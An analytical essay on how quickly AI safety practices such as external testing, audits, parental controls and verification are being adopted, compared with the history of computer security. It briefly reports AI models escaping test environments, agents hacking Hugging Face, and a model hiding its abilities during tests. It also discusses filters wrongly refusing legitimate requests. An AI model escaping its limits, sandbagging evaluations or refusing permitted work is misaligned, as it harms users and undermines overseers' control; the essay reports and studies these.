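The Future of Life Institute doubts that much of this testing is independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish what they find. METR's partners have given it access to their models and credits to use them. Testers that depend on a developer's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism, though payment doesn't prove bias and every tester needs access. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing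 it, and testing before release doesn't protect against what a model does inside the company in the meantime.

Governments have become more involved in 2026. A US executive order of 2 June created a voluntary system in which the National Security Agency runs classified tests and the government reviews AI models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of early access, down from the 90 proposed in drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

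"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers, who have reason to cooperate even without a statute after seeing a competitor's product suspended. Within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it, and opened it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

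Testing reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results. The best evidence on whether anyone does is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. It draws 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dated March 2023 to August 2026. It classifies 211 of these findings as revealing a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 as meeting its criteria for a significant risk.

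No specific and proportionate public response from the company could be found for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, because a company may fix a problem quietly or describe the fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. It may also have good reason not to publish details that would help an attacker. Software suppliers face the same risk, yet they regularly publish notices that identify a flaw, describe the correction and credit the finder. AI companies could do something similar. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a company has quietly fixed a problem or ignored it.

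### Auditors by the end of the year

An auditor examines whether a company's controls work as it claims, while a tester examines what a model can do.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this work. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published frontier safety policies, did not sign.

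The accord had no dates until December, when officials met the companies and the White House published a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
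| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check its progress |

If all six companies comply, they will have gone from jointly promising external audits to hiring auditors in 93 days. That would be very quick, but a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, an arrangement that Anderson saw fail in security certification.

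Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Incidents helped produce the accord. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had escaped the limits of a test. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the online library of AI models. The accord's wording closely reflects these incidents, with the companies promising that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the break-in.

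But politics can explain some of the pact's timing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The midterm elections were five weeks away. The incidents had alarmed people outside the industry, and both the president and the companies wanted to show they were acting while avoiding new regulation.

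### A lawsuit and a fast change

Parental controls in ChatGPT are the clearest case of an AI safety measure that followed quickly from alleged harm. OpenAI was not the first company to face a lawsuit over such harm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, aged 14, dies by suicide after long use of a Character.AI chatbot |
| October 2024 | His mother sues Character.AI, which announces new protections for minors |
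| March 2025 | Character.AI introduces activity reports for parents |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine, aged 16, dies by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT |
| 26 August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI, which says the same day that it will introduce parental controls |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into chatbots and children |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI releases the controls |
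| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |

OpenAI released the controls 34 days after the lawsuit and five and a half months after Adam Raine's death. It said some of the work was already under way, so the lawsuit probably sped up the release rather than prompting the idea. The federal inquiry may have helped keep OpenAI on schedule, but it could not have prompted the announcement, which came two weeks before the inquiry. California's law came after the controls were released.

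The case also shows that a company facing a lawsuit acts sooner than its competitors. The claim against Character.AI was public in October 2024, but OpenAI did not release parental controls until eleven months later, after a family had sued OpenAI itself. There was a similar gap between companies that suffered data breaches and peers that only read about them.

Several things made OpenAI's fast response possible. It could copy the parental controls that other consumer services had offered for years. The controls let a parent set hours of use and switch off some features, and a small team could add them without changing how the company trains its models. The claim was over a death, so the rule against suing for purely financial losses did not apply. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about liability as a remedy for AI risks apply less to a harm this visible.

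OpenAI introduced parental controls quickly, but that doesn't show that they protect many teenagers. They work only once a parent and child have linked their accounts, and the child can open another account without the parent knowing. The Raine family's complaint was also about the chatbot's behavior. The family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, an allegation the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted, and parental controls do not address this.

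### Practices that came before the harm

When Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in 2023, nobody had used an AI model to cause a biological or cyber catastrophe, and no court or regulator had demanded such a policy. Researchers at METR had proposed the idea, and people at a few companies took the risk seriously enough to try it. The policies spread as a professional norm, as threat modelling did at the Dutch organisations.

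Only a few companies adopted the norm on their own. Most of the others that published did so around a deadline they had accepted in front of governments and one another, as DiMaggio and Powell would have expected of companies that want to look as responsible as their peers. Companies that ignored the deadline faced no penalty, and the number that had published stayed at twelve after it passed.

The absence of harm may also explain why the pledges to pause were fragile. A developer that paused would lose sales and perhaps its lead, while the catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent has not happened and would mostly hurt other people. After the Raine lawsuit, by contrast, adding parental controls was probably OpenAI's cheapest option. But it isn't possible to separate the effect of harm from the effect of cost using only these two cases, because parental controls were both a response to a death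 and much easier to adopt than a pause.

### Companies that use AI

Deployers, the organisations that use AI models built by others, far outnumber frontier developers, and their practices are harder to count. Four organisations have published useful surveys: ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff; IBM, in its annual study of data breaches; the consultancy McKinsey; and the World Economic Forum.

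| Practice | Share of organisations | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 28%, up from 15% a year earlier | ISACA, 2025: about 3,000 IT audit, risk and security professionals |
| A finished AI governance policy | 37% | IBM, 2025: 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach |
| A chief executive responsible for AI governance | 28% | McKinsey, 2025: users of AI among 1,491 respondents in 101 countries |
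| A process for checking the security of AI tools before use | 64%, up from 37% a year earlier | World Economic Forum, 2026: about 800 executives and specialists in 92 countries |

None of these is a random sample of businesses. Respondents mostly work for large organisations or in risk-related jobs, so the figures probably overstate adoption among all firms that use AI. IBM's sample could instead understate it, since every organisation in it had suffered a breach. The McKinsey figure also covers only one kind of named owner, so it would exclude a company whose chief risk officer runs AI governance, even though that may be the better arrangement.

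The odds that an organisation had a process for checking a tool's security before use tripled in one year, while the odds that a BSIMM participant had a defined process for analysing designs took about seven and a half years to triple. But such a check can mean sending the supplier a questionnaire, which takes far less skill than threat modelling. The Forum also did not question the same people in both years.

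A policy can't control AI tools that the security team doesn't know about, but only 34% of the organisations with an AI governance policy in IBM's sample regularly looked for tools that staff were using without permission. Those organisations made up about 13% of the whole sample.

The evidence on budgets is the weakest. Most CISOs in the 2026 budget survey ranked AI as their top priority for any additional money, but that could include buying AI products to catch attackers as well as making the company's own AI systems safer. Finding out how many deployers have a dedicated budget for AI safety would require a survey with separate questions about each.

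## Whether the older timelines apply to AI safety

The history of computer security suggests a forecast for AI safety. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Security practices took a decade or more to become common.
2. Visible harm, law and cheaper tools led firms to adopt them.
3. AI safety practices are similar in kind to security practices.
4. The same drivers act on AI companies.
5. So AI safety practices will also take a decade or more to become common.

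The argument also depends on AI adopters being similar to the earlier adopters. This is roughly true of companies that deploy AI, which are numerous and varied like the firms in the security surveys, but not of the few companies that train frontier models.

### What the security record supports

The estimate of "a decade or more" is accurate if measured from a practice's first use. Threat modelling took 24 years to come close to a legal requirement, and web encryption took about 22 to reach half of page loads. Practices spread much faster once they could be enforced or automated, as the card industry's standard did under threat of fines and web encryption did with free certificates. A forecast for an AI practice therefore depends on whether the practice already has a working tool or an enforced deadline.

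The claim about what drives adoption needs adjusting too. Breaches changed their victims far more than anyone else, and the strongest evidence is for enforced contracts and defaults. The conduct of senior managers may also matter. A security practitioner who writes as elspood and has tested companies' defences since 2000 says in *Security Mindset* (2022) that the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was its leaders' support for security, which elspood equates with incentives. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. This is one person's experience, but it fits Microsoft's history, and it suggests that a few chief executives could speed up or stall the adoption of AI safety practices.

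### How similar the practices are

Some AI safety practices, such as guarding a model's files against theft and limiting what an AI agent may change, are ordinary security practices applied to a new product. The comparison with older practices works well for these, but less well for testing a model for dangerous abilities, because experts agree less about how to do it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues counted more than ten organisations working on overlapping aspects of AI security and safety, and took this as a sign that the industry had reached no consensus. A developer who has to show that a model will not help a terrorist must first choose among competing tests, while an administrator installing a patch can check whether the new version is running.

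Security also lacked agreed remedies in its early years. For years elspood tested one organisation's website and each time reported the same flaw, which let an attacker type program code into a form and have it run in other visitors' browsers. The organisation kept adding filters that blocked the latest attack. The proper fix was to encode whatever users typed so that browsers would treat it as text, but people in the software industry understood this only after a long run of failures.

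### Learning from failures that people survive

In elspood's view, AI researchers probably won't get that long run. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, may not see several real examples of each class of failure, because the first serious one "has a high chance of killing us". If that is right, the oldest way to develop a safety practice, in which something goes wrong and the survivors change their habits, won't work for the failures that matter most.

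The usual reply is that most AI failures are small and frequent. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a security practitioner at a software company, compares them with the safety pyramid, an old idea from industrial safety in which a few deaths sit on top of hundreds of minor accidents and thousands of near misses. It cites a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. Of the organisations that ran AI agents to communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back, as had 81% of those with the most mature governance. The essay attributes the difference to better detection, though the organisations with the most mature governance may simply have run more agents.

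More serious failures have also been survivable. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two other incidents from 2026: one at RubyGems (a public library of software components) and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light later, and the institute uses them to show how such events could go unreported.

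People can learn about large failures from small ones only if the two share a cause. Engineers who study a customer service agent that invents a refund policy will learn little about a model that hides its abilities during tests. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 were more informative, because they showed a mild form of the loss of control that worries elspood. Somebody also has to pass the lesson on, which nobody did before Three Mile Island. So elspood's argument holds for failures that have no smaller versions, or whose smaller versions stay hidden, and nobody knows how many such failures there are.

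### Safety that limits the product

Web encryption and software signing spread partly because engineers could add them without redesigning the product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues doubt that AI safety will be as easy to separate from the product. Making a model more capable can directly affect its safety, and making it safer may mean limiting its capabilities, which competing companies may refuse to do.

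Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests but wrongly refuses 1% of the others. Each day it blocks 95 dangerous requests and refuses almost 10,000 legitimate ones, or about 105 for every dangerous request it blocks. A patch has no comparable drawback. It may break something, but if it works, customers keep the same product without the flaw. A better filter that wrongly refuses only 0.1% of legitimate requests would still give about 1,000 customers a day a reason to complain.

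The conflict does not affect every safety measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to encourage control of AI because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business. This is convincing for failures that customers notice. A company has a strong reason to stop its agent from deleting a client's database, because it would lose the client. But a model that helps one user in a million to grow a pathogen has done what that user asked, and the other customers see nothing wrong. Measures against failures that customers notice should therefore spread faster than restrictions on dangerous abilities. The weakening of developers' pledges to pause is consistent with this.

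### Competition

AI companies face some of the same drivers as other firms, but rivalry may weaken them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in the *Washington University Law Review* that AI labs underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to pay for the harm they cause to society (Kolt (2024)). Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about liability are consistent with his argument. Security offers a discouraging precedent, since elspood had to reconcile some employers' fear of a breach with the knowledge that TJX's shares had quickly recovered from one.

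Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to the bottom are common and can be fixed. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety record and moved ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for lax safety.

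The sample is small, at four companies counting Tesla, and their circumstances favoured safety. Self-driving cars crash in public, investigators can identify the maker, and officials can revoke its permit. Frontier AI developers have no comparable operating licence, although the American government showed that it can interrupt a release when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June.

The heads of the leading companies may want some restraint themselves. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were all backing calls to slow AI down by September 2026, perhaps for self-serving reasons. A company that would accept a limit only if its rivals did too is in much the same position as a railroad before the air-brake law of 1893. If the executives are sincere, a law that binds every developer might change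 their conduct faster than voluntary promises would.

### Reasons to expect faster adoption

A safety practice needs only a few decisions to spread among frontier developers, just as air brakes needed only a few to spread among the western railroads. For example, a single White House accord covered six AI companies.

AI safety can also use departments and procedures that computer security had to build from nothing. A large company that wants to control its AI agents usually already has a chief information security officer, internal auditors and a questionnaire for suppliers. American banks have an even closer precedent. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance on the risk that a bank's quantitative models are wrong or misused. Under the guidance, banks should have people independent of a model's builders challenge it and internal auditors review the whole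 process, even when a supplier built the model. A bank can extend that routine to an AI system that scores loan applicants.

Existing departments don't always have the right skills, though. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* points out that a team skilled at protecting networks may not be able to tell whether a medical triage model disadvantages some patients. If a company gives AI safety to such a team without training or new staff, the team will be responsible for work it can't do.

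### Proofs written by AI

AI has already made formal verification, a demanding security practice, much cheaper. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, and even a 100-byte input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, which few companies could afford.

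In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

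Claude has written 180 million lines of proofs, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Ten months earlier, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) had predicted in *Prediction* that AI would transform the economics of verification for this reason. He wrote that if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

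The guarantees cover only inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of one type of chip running Linux. They also rule out only certain kinds of failure and don't establish that the libraries do their job correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the point is sound, because a proof that a program never crashes does not rule out the design mistakes that threat modelling is meant to catch.

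The same limit makes proofs less useful for AI models themselves. An engineer can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of harmless behaviour in every conversation. Making proofs easier to produce should therefore help most with the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that confines an agent during a test.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers formal verification mainstream after a year of new companies and interest from well-known developers. These are signs of attention but don't show that most software firms use it. However, few could afford the practice in 2025, and it now has a cheap tool. Web encryption began to spread quickly once it reached the same point.

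Haste can cause problems of its own. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted a rise in cyber incidents, some of which companies blamed on having to patch so quickly that their systems crashed (Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*).

### Whether there is time for a slow spread

A ten-year lag matters less if AI takes decades to reach the places where it could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this by distinguishing AI methods, which improve quickly, from the products built on them and people's use of those products. Factories had electric power for almost 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

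Safety concerns slow adoption in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives institutions time to adapt.

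People who expect a much faster change point to how quickly AI models are improving. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time. That length, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. METR also found that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because AI contributed to the research. Zvi thinks superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not.

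A logistic curve shows how much the speed of adoption matters on this timescale. Suppose 10% of firms have a safety practice today, and it takes either 12 years or three to reach 90%.

| Years from now | Firms covered, 12-year spread | Firms covered, 3-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 32% |
| 2 | 19% | 68% |
| 3 | 25% | 90% |
| 6 | 50% | Over 99% |

As coverage grows from 10% to 90%, the odds rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. Two years is a sixth of the 12-year slow spread, so the odds are multiplied by 81^(1/6), or about 2.1, and coverage reaches 19%. Two years is two-thirds of the three-year fast spread, so the odds are multiplied by 81^(2/3), or about 18.7, and coverage reaches 68%.

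If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every three to four months, it would grow 64 to 256 times over those two years. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would still grow about elevenfold. Four in five firms would still lack a practice designed for much weaker models if it followed the slow spread, and a third would if it followed the fast one.

Longer tasks on a benchmark are evidence about AI methods, so they do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who are making a claim about use and say it holds however fast methods improve. In their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, and they complain that readers moved towards theirs merely because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. Better evidence would come from questions on which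 the two sides expect different answers.

| Question | If AI spreads slowly | If capability outruns institutions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon do organisations use new models for high-stakes decisions? | Years or decades after release | Months after release | Mostly old techniques in the roughly 50 uses listed; no recent count |
| How quickly do growth and employment change? | Gradually | Abruptly | Average growth and unemployment below 5% in the United States in spring 2026 |
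| Where does serious harm begin? | In products that customers and regulators can watch | Inside developers, or with attackers | Both, including the models that escaped their tests |

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, while the models have improved about as fast as their opponents expected. The case for a slow spread is weakest for deliberate attacks, which matter most for safety practices. In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They also estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by at most a few months. They would use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, since restricting models would not hold attackers off for long.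 But hospitals and power companies would have to improve their security much faster than they have in the past.

Developers can also use a new model before others adopt it. The company that trained an AI system may be running it on the day training ends, even if a hospital puts off buying it for five years.

### Frontier developers

The older timelines are a poor guide to how soon frontier developers will adopt a practice on paper. A single deadline can apply to most of them, as it did with safety policies, so a practice that loses them few sales could spread from first use to most developers in one to three years. External audits and incident reports are probably practices of this kind.

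Timelines are harder to estimate for measures that delay a release or remove a profitable ability, because companies may never adopt them reliably without a rule that also binds their competitors. After past disasters, safety rules took from about eight months to more than seven years to arrive, and sometimes never came.

The security record is more useful for judging whether developers will do the work well. Companies let their compliance with the card standard lapse between assessments even though a contract required it, and AI developers have to redo their safety work for each new model. A lag that would be short in another industry may also be too long in this one, because at the recent rate, the tasks that leading models can handle become 8 to 16 times as long in a year.

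### Deployers

The older timelines fit deployers better, though recent surveys suggest a somewhat faster pace for the simplest practices. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the growth that the World Economic Forum found in security checks on AI tools would take a practice from 10% to 90% adoption in about four years. IBM found that 26% of companies had a chief AI officer, up from about 11% two years earlier, which implies about eight years for the same rise. By the same calculation, the defined processes for analysing designs in BSIMM would take 28 years.

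Each estimate uses only two points in time, and the samples are not random, so only the large differences mean much. A chief AI officer may also be responsible more for promoting AI than for restraining it. But the order fits earlier experience, since appointing someone or sending a questionnaire takes far less skill than working out how an AI agent could go wrong in a particular business.

Most large deployers will therefore probably have a policy, a named owner and some check on suppliers before 2030. Careful analysis of their own systems could easily take until the late 2030s because the skill is scarce, unless AI learns to do that analysis reliably. Banks should be early because their regulators already expect them to challenge their models. The EU AI Act adds pressure on other sectors by requiring organisations that use AI for purposes such as hiring to arrange human oversight and monitor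 the system's performance.

Small firms will depend mostly on their suppliers for AI safeguards. If a supplier makes its AI agent ask permission before deleting files or sending money, a business with nine employees gets that safeguard on the first day. If the setting is optional, many such businesses will never turn it on.
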